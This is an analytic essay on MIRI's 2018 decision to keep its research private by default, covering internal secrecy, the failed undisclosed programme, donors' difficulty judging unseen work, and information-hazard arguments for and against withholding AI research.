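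When MIRI set up closed retreats and research rooms, researchers, including Soares, reported thinking more freely and having brainstorming sessions that went further. We should take this seriously as a report of how it felt. David Manheim, another reader who replied on LessWrong, recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that keeping what you think apart from what you discuss has a real downside. So people probably do hold back from thinking about ideas they might not be able to share safely, both at MIRI and elsewhere.

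It is much less clear that closed rooms lead to better research. MIRI had no comparison group, and a retreat also takes people away from their desks and email to spend whole days with colleagues they like. They might have felt just as free at a retreat whose notes went online a month later. The researchers also knew why the rooms were closed, and most had presumably accepted the reasoning. A session that ranges further and wider isn't necessarily more productive, and outsiders couldn't judge the resulting ideas, which were private. A fairer test would have sent the same people to open and closed retreats and asked someone who didn't know which was which to rate the results.

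Soares wrote that MIRI encouraged a "conservative security mindset", in which many insights near alignment counted as potentially relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless". People who work under that assumption will naturally be nervous about their own ideas, which is another explanation for the flinch. To some extent, then, the policy relieved a worry that MIRI had encouraged. This is no criticism if the worry was justified, but if it was exaggerated, MIRI could have reduced the flinch more easily by worrying less.

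*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) gives a less favorable account. Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran workshops with MIRI.) She writes that MIRI became very secretive as leading staff came to expect AGI sooner. Managers told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. If researchers' projects overlapped, an executive would put them in touch. Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about the question would make AGI come sooner.

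Taylor's account, like Soares's, is one person's testimony, and commenters disputed other parts of it. It still balances the reports from the retreats, because the same fear that led MIRI to encourage open discussion at closed retreats also led it to restrict discussion between colleagues. Taylor's account also concerns a different kind of secret, a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Such forecasts are part of the case for worrying about AI, and outsiders need to be able to examine that case.

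Soares's remaining reason may be a response to this situation. He said the policy let researchers share ideas inside MIRI first and judge whether they were dangerous before MIRI shared them with the world. Previously, a nervous researcher might not have mentioned an idea at all, even if the fear was unfounded, whereas now colleagues could hear it and help judge it. This seems a real improvement, if it worked as he described, and it is the best of the six reasons because it lets more people check an idea.

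But MIRI could have had that benefit without making secrecy the default. Researchers could have shared everything internally, with a rule that someone review each result within, say, a year and that it be published unless the reviewer objected. The judgment would still come after internal sharing, but a result would be published if nobody acted, whereas under MIRI's rule it stayed private. That difference matters in a busy institute where explaining things was officially a low priority. Soares mentioned in the announcement that he had solved the original version of an old problem about how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. He wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." It was still forthcoming when MIRI reviewed the year.

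### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out working with people. It would lose some of the benefit of speeding up others' research, and get less insight and feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. Donors would know less about what they were supporting, and keeping secrets would cause social and practical problems. Soares planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about slowing others down, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the remaining drawbacks in full.

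MIRI responded to the recruitment problem by meeting people in person. In 2018 it ran eight workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk. One participant joined full-time that year and four took internships. Applicants still had to commit without seeing much. Shlegeris, who did most of the technical interviewing of engineers, invited questions about MIRI in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He warned readers that he couldn't answer many of them because much of his work wasn't public.

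The list of costs leaves out the possibility that MIRI was wrong. It describes outsiders as people who might supply "useful scientific insights and feedback", which treats them as a help to research that is already heading in the right direction, but they can also show that it isn't. John Maxwell, a reader who broadly supported MIRI, made this point with an engineering practice he attributed to NASA. Three independent teams write software to the same specification, and the spacecraft follows the majority when the versions disagree, because the teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. A single team working in private on a new foundation for optimization doesn't have this protection against its own mistakes.

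The replies to the announcement show that outsiders can offer useful criticism with very little information. Maxwell noticed that MIRI was using the word "optimization" both for finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. He argued that these have little in common and that mixing them up was making MIRI more confused. Charlie Steiner doubted that any replacement for today's methods would be easy to understand, because a system that recognizes cats has to be complicated however you build it. They may both have been mistaken, but they were questioning basic assumptions of the secret programme after reading only a few sentences about it, and we can only guess what problems they would have found in the rest.

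When MIRI published its research openly, most machine-learning researchers ignored it, but a few people examined it closely and criticized it in public. In a discussion headed *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, for example, a reader disputed MIRI's interpretation of an unfavorable report on its research by Open Philanthropy, a large funder. After the 2018 decision, readers had less research to examine. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* calls MIRI's secrecy understandable, but complains that in some areas nobody really knows what the institute tried, or whether it failed. Failures are often the most useful results to share, because they save other people from repeating them, and most of them wouldn't help anyone build a dangerous machine.

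MIRI had considered these drawbacks prohibitive in earlier years. Soares explained that the policy became workable once outreach seemed less like the institute's strength and money was less of a constraint. Waiting until then made sense, but MIRI therefore stopped sharing its research by default around the time it came to depend less on persuading others, so the people who might have objected most effectively had less influence.

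### How much the reasons were meant to prove

Soares wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed, "but not necessarily why", and was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same. Critics therefore can't show that the decision was wrong just by showing that each of his reasons is incomplete, because he may have had better reasons that he left out.

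The announcement is good evidence that MIRI's leaders sincerely feared speeding up AI and had thought about the costs, but it gives outsiders little reason to think they judged the balance correctly. Donors had to trust Soares about both the research and the reasons for keeping it private. The post also doesn't justify other organizations copying the policy, because Soares chose to leave out the parts that would have to persuade them.

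The rule was open to interpretation. One MIRI researcher took it to mean that if everyone involved in a project thought the work should obviously be public, it should be published without much bureaucracy. On this view, the policy served researchers by removing the pressure to publish before they were ready. It would be most useful when some part of them felt uneasy, because incentives in machine learning favor publishing and people are quick to decide that their work is obviously safe. The announcement set a stricter rule, under which a release would usually need a specific safety benefit. If MIRI followed the researcher's version, outsiders could take its silence about a project as a sign that someone there had doubts about releasing it, but under the stricter rule they could infer almost nothing from that silence.

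Early on, Axios called the policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work. Most commenters on LessWrong accepted that MIRI meant well and was probably right to concentrate on research. Pace thought the policy was very bad for outreach and for building a field of alignment researchers, but sensible for an institute that had given up on both for the next few years. That judgment depended on the research going well, and nobody outside MIRI could check whether it was.

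## What came of MIRI's undisclosed research, and how funders judged it

Almost everything outsiders know about how the private research went comes from MIRI's own reports to its supporters. The early ones were hopeful. In *2018 Update* (2018), which announced the secrecy policy, Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the new research to "die soon", and that some of them hoped it might eventually help with every basic problem of alignment. The following May, *2018 in review* (2019) described MIRI's progress as "steady and significant" but much slower than the institute would have liked, partly because software is slow to develop.

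By December 2019, when MIRI (2019) asked donors for another $1 million, Soares was less cheerful. He still had "a sense of steady progress", by which he meant that he felt less confused each week. After hours on a difficulty, he and his colleagues would realize that they had been thinking about it wrongly and feel that they understood more. They might notice, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was disappointed by how long this was taking. He had expected exciting results sooner, and thought they would come "reasonably soon".

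In December 2020 MIRI (2020) told supporters that its new research had made limited progress and that its leaders were looking for something more promising. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep making it their main effort. This was partly because progress was slow, and they thought slow work would be no use if AGI arrived first. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. According to Bourgon's 2024 strategy update, MIRI kept supporting the programme on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

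MIRI's candor here makes deliberate deception unlikely. An institute that cared mainly about money could have kept reporting steady progress, because nobody outside could have contradicted it. But the admission also suggests that the researchers' feeling of progress was a poor guide to how the project would turn out. Soares may really have been less confused every week, yet a year later he had lost hope in the project. If outsiders had been able to read the work in 2019, somebody would probably have asked what this growing clarity allowed MIRI to do that it couldn't do before.

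### What MIRI spent and what it published

MIRI's total spending more than tripled over these years, while it put out far fewer formal publications. The spending figures come from its fundraising posts (MIRI 2018 and those of the two later years), and the paper counts come from its publication list as of July 2026.

| Year | Total spending | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | 7 |
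| 2018 | about $3.5 million | 2 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | 3 |
| 2020 | just over $7.4 million | 1 |

The total of about $19 million is an upper limit on what the failed programme cost. The same money also paid for the older Agent Foundations research, workshops and recruitment, and, in 2020, moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. MIRI hasn't said how much went to the programme.

The number of papers is also a rough measure. Much of MIRI's public work appeared as forum posts, which the list leaves out, and one good paper can matter more than ten others. In 2019 Hubinger, then newly arrived at MIRI, and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about the danger that a trained system might pursue goals of its own. MIRI was extremely happy with the research and discussion the paper had started elsewhere. Some of the private work may have been just as good, but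 nobody outside MIRI could build on it. In 2020 MIRI added that most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default, and that what it published was unrepresentative of the whole.

### Why outsiders can't tell what went wrong

Soares didn't know why the project had failed. He thought MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the theory might have been flawed. If MIRI carried it out badly, another team might succeed with the same idea. If the problem was too hard, that would be some evidence that alignment is hard, though only for approaches like this one. If the theory was flawed, trying again would be a waste of time.

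To decide between them, an outsider would need to know what the theory predicted and what happened when MIRI tested it. Suppose the theory implied that a certain kind of program would learn a task in a way that people could follow. If MIRI built the program and nobody could follow it, that would be evidence against the theory. If the programmers never got it to run properly, they wouldn't have tested the theory. MIRI hasn't released even its predictions and results. Publication might not have settled the question, since Soares had access to everything and still couldn't decide. But he was judging a theory he had helped invent and his own management of the project, and it would have been easier for someone else to say that either was the problem.

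Even an inconclusive report would have been useful. MIRI was trying to replace gradient descent with a method that people could understand from the start, which few others have attempted on that scale. A short account of the idea, the main experiments and the point where the work got stuck would let the next team start from there. It would also let people who doubt that such a method is possible see whether MIRI ran into the obstacles they expected.

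In 2020, MIRI had a reason not to publish an explanation of why its research programme failed. It is hard to explain why an idea failed without explaining the idea, and many of MIRI's researchers, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory, so if it had been dangerous before, it still was. That reason is weaker now. Soares argued in 2018 that abstract theory would have little time to influence AI capabilities if AGI was close, and MIRI's leaders now think it is close. Yet MIRI's publication list, which runs to 2025, includes no paper about what the programme tried or why it failed.

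### The promised tiling result

Outsiders were supposed to see at least one result from this period, the paper Soares had promised on how an AI system could trust a successor it builds. MIRI calls this the "tiling agents" problem, which also covers systems that modify themselves. A property "tiles" if a system that has it will make only changes that preserve it. This matters for safety because people have to make sure that a system that would remove its own safety constraints never gets the chance.

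MIRI first studied the problem using formal logic. It considered a cautious agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and that must decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The agent therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself.

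In its 2018 fundraiser, MIRI listed several recent public results and told donors that these were "relatively small" compared with two forthcoming papers. Hubinger and his co-authors published one of the papers the next year as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The other, Soares's paper on tiling agents, is still missing from MIRI's publication list nearly eight years later. His only listed paper on the subject dates from 2014.

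The problem may have come to seem less worthwhile. Abram Demski, the MIRI researcher who kept working on it longest, wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) that he had lost interest in the logical version because results based on probability seemed strong enough and looked less suspicious. He also mentioned many unpublished results and ideas, and knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it.

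MIRI is unlikely to have thought this result too dangerous to release, since it had promised to release it. Soares probably never got round to writing it up, as he had already said that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers. But outsiders can't tell whether a result was never written up, was suppressed by MIRI, or turned out to contain a mistake. Donors heard about the solution as a sign of progress, and they still can't check whether it is correct.

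### The donor's dilemma

A reviewer who posts as Larks compared AI safety organizations' research with their budgets each year and wrote publicly about what donors should do. In 2018 Larks found that, with a few exceptions, MIRI had published essentially nothing to review. Larks saw that to stop recommending MIRI for this reason would reward the wrong behavior, because donors who refuse to fund secret research encourage groups to reveal dangerous ideas in order to get funded. But if donors fund it on the word of people who say that it is important and has to be secret, charlatans can take advantage of them.

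Suppose ten groups keep their research private. Three are doing work that a donor would value at $5 million each, and the other seven have nothing. The donor could give all ten $1 million each and get $15 million worth of research for $10 million, even without knowing which three have valuable work. But once other groups with nothing to show learn that this donor funds secret research, they will want to become secretive too. If ten of them do and the donor funds them as well, the same $15 million worth of research will cost $20 million.

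Larks also suggested that a group might publish nothing because its researchers had failed to produce anything worth publishing, enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets, or were doing something bad and didn't want to get caught. Larks didn't accuse MIRI of any of these. A year later, Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed their work was important. But Larks also noted that talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on something pointless.

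The first of these possibilities describes the failed project fairly well, since it didn't produce the results Soares hoped for, although MIRI adopted its nondisclosure policy before anyone knew that. The second is harder to judge. MIRI's researchers did overestimate how well the work was going, but they gave it up after about three years, and people who were merely enjoying their secrets would have had little reason to do that. Nothing that has come out about the research supports the third.

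Larks considered three remedies. Donors could rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but Larks didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, met this standard. Donors could hope that employees would leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking anything hazardous, though this would be hard to do. Or major donors could read the secret research and vouch for it to smaller donors. This seems the most practical remedy, but in 2018 Larks didn't know of any such arrangement, and noted that MIRI might be keeping one secret.

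Secrecy probably cost MIRI some donations. Its 2019 fundraiser raised about $601,000 of a $1 million goal, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors disagreed with the nondisclosure policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. The review also mentioned falling cryptocurrency prices, changes in American tax law and the absence of a very large gift, so it is impossible to say how much of the shortfall came from secrecy.

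### Were outsiders checking the work before?

Ben Pace, who had defended the policy when MIRI announced it, replied to Larks that little had changed. He argued that most academics and companies had taken no interest in MIRI's research when it was open. A handful of people, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had engaged with it seriously, and Pace recalled that Christiano had mostly said he didn't see why it would work. Pace thought it unlikely that any of them would have proved that it couldn't. He trusted MIRI because he had read a good deal of its philosophy and thought that its leaders reasoned well. He often found the technical research confusing, and his support had never depended on experts checking it.

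Pace also pointed out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result, so it was a mistake to assume that MIRI was being secretive to cover up a lack of results. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that MIRI had any results after 2018.

Pace was probably right that few people had examined the open research closely, but he underestimated how much those few could matter. A donor learns something when an able outsider says "I don't see why this would work", even without a proof that it won't. In the same discussion, Pace agreed with another reader who remembered that Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, had made a substantial donation after its reviewers liked the logical induction paper. Pace added that they had earlier thought MIRI's work was "pretty terrible". So one published result seems to have changed an important funder's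 mind, and a private result couldn't have done that unless MIRI had shown it to the funder.

He also had reservations about the policy. He thought it was bad for public discussion, wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results such as the tiling result, and said that Soares's yearly comments on progress were one of the main things he had to go on. Without them, he would have worried about learning after five years that the researchers had long known the project was doomed. He got the bad news after only one year, because MIRI kept reporting its progress in general terms. Such reports take little effort and reveal almost nothing dangerous.

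A researcher whom MIRI funded suggested a simpler solution to Larks, judging an organization by its public output regardless of what it does in private. On this view, secret research is like management overhead. It uses some of a donor's money without directly producing a benefit, and what matters is whether the visible results are worth the total cost. The researcher made most of their own work public and generally avoided research that seemed likely to increase risk.

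This rule is fair, any donor can apply it, and it protects donors against charlatans, who would have nothing to show. But overhead is a small part of most charities' work, whereas secret research was most of MIRI's. A donor who followed the rule in 2020 would have had to decide whether a few theoretical papers and posts justified $7.4 million. Donors who follow the rule also give no credit for secret research, however good, so a group that depended on them would be under pressure to publish. The rule leaves that half of Larks's dilemma unsolved.

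Larks thought MIRI's isolation was already visible in its dealings with academic philosophers, and suspected that secrecy had made it worse. Two philosophers had criticized functional decision theory, one of MIRI's main contributions to the study of rational choice. Larks considered their objections to the theory mistaken, but thought they had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were attacking. MIRI responded that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had accepted a decision theory paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

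MIRI had published functional decision theory in 2017, so the 2018 policy can't have caused that misunderstanding. The philosophers could find the mistake because the work was public. If MIRI's private research contained similar mistakes about other people's work, the specialists who would have noticed them never saw the research.

### The largest grants

Small donors had little influence on MIRI's budget by this time. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support MIRI reported for 2020. In 2017, before MIRI announced its policy, the funder had awarded it $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant of about $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest yet, $7,703,750. The money was for general support, so MIRI could spend it on public or private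 research.

Open Philanthropy set the size of the last two grants by pooling the judgments of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) Open Philanthropy referred readers to earlier write-ups for its reasons and said that it saw the basic pros and cons similarly. It didn't discuss in either announcement how the secrecy policy had affected its judgment, although the policy had changed what anyone could find out about MIRI.

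The announcement also didn't say whether any committee members had seen the private research. Some may have, since Soares wanted to be able to share findings selectively. If so, the grant was close to the arrangement Larks had suggested, and smaller donors might reasonably have given it weight. If not, the committee was judging MIRI by its past results, public work and people, as Pace did. Combining the members' judgments would cancel out some individual errors, but it couldn't supply information none of them had. The committee members and MIRI's staff all reviewed the announcement before publication. They could have added a sentence saying whether someone independent had looked at the work, without revealing anything about it.

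### Secrecy between colleagues

When outsiders can't see research, criticism from colleagues matters more. MIRI had a rule against colleagues asking one another about projects, and the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she learned almost nothing about the secret work. When she disagreed with the institute's view that AGI was coming soon, people tried hard to change her mind and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the wider community said she must think she was a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She later published the kind of forecasts people had discouraged her from writing and invited readers to judge how dangerous they were.

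Soares replied that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them. He recognized some of the conversations but felt she had misunderstood him. She wrote, for instance, that he had said "we" must carry out a particular plan involving advanced AI. He explained that the plan was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had never been very confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. He also worried that other people might be afraid to criticize a former employer if the employer always turned up to argue, and he said little more. His reply didn't address the rule about not asking colleagues what they were doing.

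Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, and Soares said one purpose of the policy was to let researchers share ideas more freely inside the institute. We therefore can't judge from her account how much colleagues criticized one another's work between 2018 and 2020.

One reader of her post worried about a different pressure on researchers. The reader imagined an organization that campaigns against taxes and hires honest economists. If the economists found that some taxes help the economy, they might hesitate to tell a boss who had built a career on saying the opposite. Similarly, a researcher at an institute known for warning that alignment is extremely difficult might be slow to suggest an easy solution. Someone else objected that MIRI was plainly a research organization, not an advocacy group, since it had said almost nothing in public for four years. That was reasonable in 2021, but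 MIRI now campaigns for a halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, which makes the reader's concern harder to dismiss.

### The 2025 fundraiser

The 2024 change of strategy made much of MIRI's new work easier to judge. MIRI lists no papers for 2022 or 2023 but seven for 2024 and 2025, mostly on how governments could detect, limit or halt dangerous AI development, which must be public to be useful. But MIRI had less need to persuade small donors. It had planned a formal fundraiser for 2024, its first since 2019, but called it off when it had just over two years of spending in reserve, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). Larks had warned in 2018 that large reserves can insulate a charity from the need to convince donors of its value.

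When MIRI asked the public for money again, a reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) requested a list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the past several years. The reader accepted that some projects might be too dangerous to describe, but suggested that MIRI could still disclose roughly what kind of projects they were, how many hours had been spent on them, whether they were ongoing and whether they had led to anything.

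A staff member answered that people made too much of MIRI's secrecy. MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but the staff member said this wasn't why it published only some of its outputs and budgets, and only in some years. By this account, MIRI mostly wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one. The staff member cited a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can demonstrate the value of their work within an hour, and everyone else needs a salary. Donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product, the staff member said, should give less to MIRI.

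This defense is more modest than the one Soares gave in 2018 and in some ways more convincing. Many good funders support people rather than projects, and research would suffer if scientists had to justify every month's work. But these are reasons not to require strict accounting in advance, and the reader had asked mostly about the past. People on a salary generally have a boss who can see what they did last year. The reader pointed out that other charities in the same field also change direction often and still answer such questions, and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and which failures had been reasonable bets.

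This time the staff member replied as an individual, not for the institute, and said that the Agent Foundations research and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were clear successes. The staff member also said that a large research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The description fits the programme that Soares had given up on, but the dates don't, because that programme began in 2017 and its leaders had lost hope by the end of 2020. The staff member may have meant an attempt to rescue that programme, a different project, or the same programme with the dates slightly wrong. Outsiders have no way to find out, which is the kind of problem the reader had complained about.

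The staff member also thought people at MIRI were pretty well calibrated about their projects' chances of working, meaning that projects given a 20% chance succeed about one time in five. If that's true, a donor who can't follow the research could still rely on MIRI's own estimates. But nobody could check it unless MIRI published the estimates and the outcomes, which it could do without describing the projects. The staff member gave no figures and didn't say how many hours had gone into the private research.

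## Information hazards and the case for withholding knowledge

MIRI kept its research private for fear of advancing AI capabilities, a risk that is one example of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives the usual definition, which is a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogs the ways knowledge can do damage but doesn't try to estimate how often it does, or how the damage compares with the benefits. Calling something an information hazard therefore identifies a risk without settling whether anyone should withhold the information.

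The most familiar kind of information hazard is a recipe for misuse, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Bostrom calls this a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. Sometimes a general idea is enough, since a capable person can work out the rest. Rivals can also learn that something is worth trying just by seeing that it is possible.

Ideas that speed up AI are a different kind of hazard, because they can cause harm without anyone misusing them. A company might adopt a faster training method with good intentions and still contribute to harm if AI becomes powerful before anyone can control it. Bostrom's closest category is the "development hazard", in which progress gives people new abilities that have bad consequences, even without an enemy. MIRI and Conjecture worry mostly about this kind of hazard.

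Drawing attention to an idea can also do harm, even if the idea is already public. Someone who wants to cause damage has many methods to consider, and experts who publicly worry about one may draw that person to it. For this reason, Conjecture's policy forbids staff from revealing even that the company is interested in a known technique for training AI faster.

Finally, information can hurt the person who receives it. In 1997 a Japanese cartoon with flashing lights sent 685 children to hospital, and Bostrom also imagines a dying mother who would be happier not knowing that her son has been killed. People sometimes picture this kind of harm when they hear that an AI laboratory guards infohazards. A warning is usually enough to protect the hearer, who can choose not to listen. But a recipe or a faster training method mostly endangers other people, so the hearer's consent doesn't settle whether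 to share it.

Bostrom's broad catalog also includes "embarrassment hazards" and risks to a company's intellectual property. By his definition, a company that hides a failed safety test to protect its share price is managing an information hazard. Privacy of this sort isn't always bad. Bostrom cites a study that found Federal Reserve officials voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts of their meetings would become public. Still, the fear of catastrophe doesn't justify hiding an embarrassment, and Conjecture's policy sensibly excludes reputational hazards.

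### The argument for withholding

Suppose a group has made a discovery and has to decide whether to publish it. The argument for keeping quiet has four premises:

- Spreading the information would do more harm than good.
- Other people would not soon find it or publish it themselves.
- The group can keep the secret.
- The people making this decision are competent to judge it.

If all four are true, the group should usually withhold the discovery. The chance that others will find it and the chance of a leak both reduce what secrecy can achieve. Say, with invented numbers, that publishing would do 10 units of harm and 3 units of good, that there is an even chance that nobody else will publish soon, and that the group has an 80% chance of keeping the secret. Withholding makes a difference only if nobody else publishes and nobody leaks, so its expected benefit is

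0.5 × 0.8 × (10 − 3) = 2.8

The group should withhold a discovery, even a quite dangerous one, only if the harm from secrecy is less than 2.8, counting lost criticism, duplicated work and outsiders' distrust.

### Would publication do more harm than good?

Whether to publish a recipe depends on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that affect this balance. Attackers gain little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication brings more people to work on a defense, if a good defense exists, and if it is easy to spread.

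Publishing a software flaw after giving the maker some warning generally helps, because the maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many apartment buildings and hotels use, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. The researcher came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case for publishing is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

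Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was more like physical locks than like software, which is easier to patch. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This works because people recognize one another by voice, a useful habit that can't be patched. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to screen ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

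They also pointed out that researchers can publish only part of their work. Publication most benefits people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, and who these people are depends on what the researchers release. A new insight helps experts, working code helps amateurs, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. A group could therefore publish its findings and keep its code private.

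Their framework is deliberately narrow. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing and hold them to account. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse, so it barely covers the case of a well-meaning competitor who adopts a faster training method.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI only modestly. He worried more that it would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the leader from the rest. A developer with a long lead can spend six more months making a finished system safe, or accept a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, but a developer whose rival is a week behind may feel unable to. Keeping algorithms secret could therefore improve safety, provided that the leader uses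 its lead for that purpose. Outsiders would want evidence that it will, such as a public commitment that someone can enforce.

Bostrom also pointed out that openness lets outsiders correct developers' bias about safety. Developers find out quickly when their system can't do something, but they get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. He concluded that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't lead to too much openness of other kinds. He also favored openness about an organization's goals and governance, but was ambivalent about openness on capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. His paper therefore supports organizations that cite the race as a reason for hiding code, but gives almost no support to those that cite it as a reason for hiding their risk analysis.

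Much of the disagreement about MIRI and Conjecture is over how often safety findings are also capabilities findings. Both organizations fear that this is common. The question is empirical, but the groups with the most relevant examples keep them private.

The case for secrecy also changes over time. Bostrom thought openness would do less harm while advanced AI was still far off, since the information would spread anyway before the last stage of the race. That argument supported publishing more strongly in 2018 than it does now. Soares, writing about abstract theory, thought instead that secrecy mattered less if AGI was close. Both can be right, because a rival might use a training trick next week, while a theorem might take ten years to matter.

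### Would others find it soon anyway?

Researchers who want to publish often say that somebody else will do so in a few months, and it is reasonable to ask whether that is true. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, gathered the literature on information hazards and recommended considering how much effect the information could have and how rare it is. If many people know it or soon will, controlling what people do with it is better than trying to hide it.

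Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should ignore the possibility that a colleague will publish first. If everyone acted on that possibility, everyone would publish, even when the whole field would have preferred silence. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make. This works well when the other researchers are similar people who might follow the same rule, but poorly when a rival will publish whatever anyone else does.

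The case for withholding research depends heavily on whether attackers could work it out alone, but attackers differ in ability. A government's scientists might reproduce research that an ordinary criminal never could. One contributor to a discussion that Nonlinear summarized argued that a typical terrorist is no mastermind and may miss an idea that seems obvious to an expert, but could still learn it from a paper.

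There is evidence on the other side too. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy kept important decisions from public scrutiny. If magazine journalists could do that, a small AI group should hesitate to assume that only its own members could have had an idea.

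### Will the secret hold?

Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all of the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74% (0.99^30). That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%. Conjecture concluded that if it told everybody everything, its secrets would get out.

The calculation is rough, because it treats one person's slip as independent of another's and gives no length of time, although Conjecture itself says that a secret is easier to keep for one month than for ten years. But it shows why a company would divide up its secrets. Suppose that 30 people work in six teams of five, that each team has one secret, and that everyone is 95% reliable. Each secret has a 77% chance of surviving, compared with 21% if all 30 knew it. The chance that all six survive is still 21%, because 30 people still have to stay quiet.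 Dividing people into teams therefore limits how much leaks when somebody slips, but doesn't make a leak less likely.

Secrets can leak quickly. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the internal numbers that would let anyone run it themselves. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI had planned to release them anyway, so the leak only shortened the delay that a staged release is meant to provide.

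Trying to suppress information can also make it more popular. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Nonlinear's summary points out that people usually hear about such cases only when suppression fails, so nobody knows how often it backfires. The danger is probably smaller for a group that withheld information from the start than for one that tries to retract what it has already published.

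### Who should judge?

Competent, well-meaning people still make mistakes, and a harmful one becomes more likely as more of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a dangerous virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the person with the most favorable view of sharing it decides for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the object is worth.

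Take five groups that have all made the same discovery. Publishing it would be harmful, with a true value of −1. Each group estimates the value separately and makes a random error, which follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate comes out above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16%, so a group holds back about 84% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is

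1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 0.58

A single group would wrongly publish about one time in six, but with five groups it is more likely than not that at least one would, even though none of them is selfish, careless or biased towards publishing.

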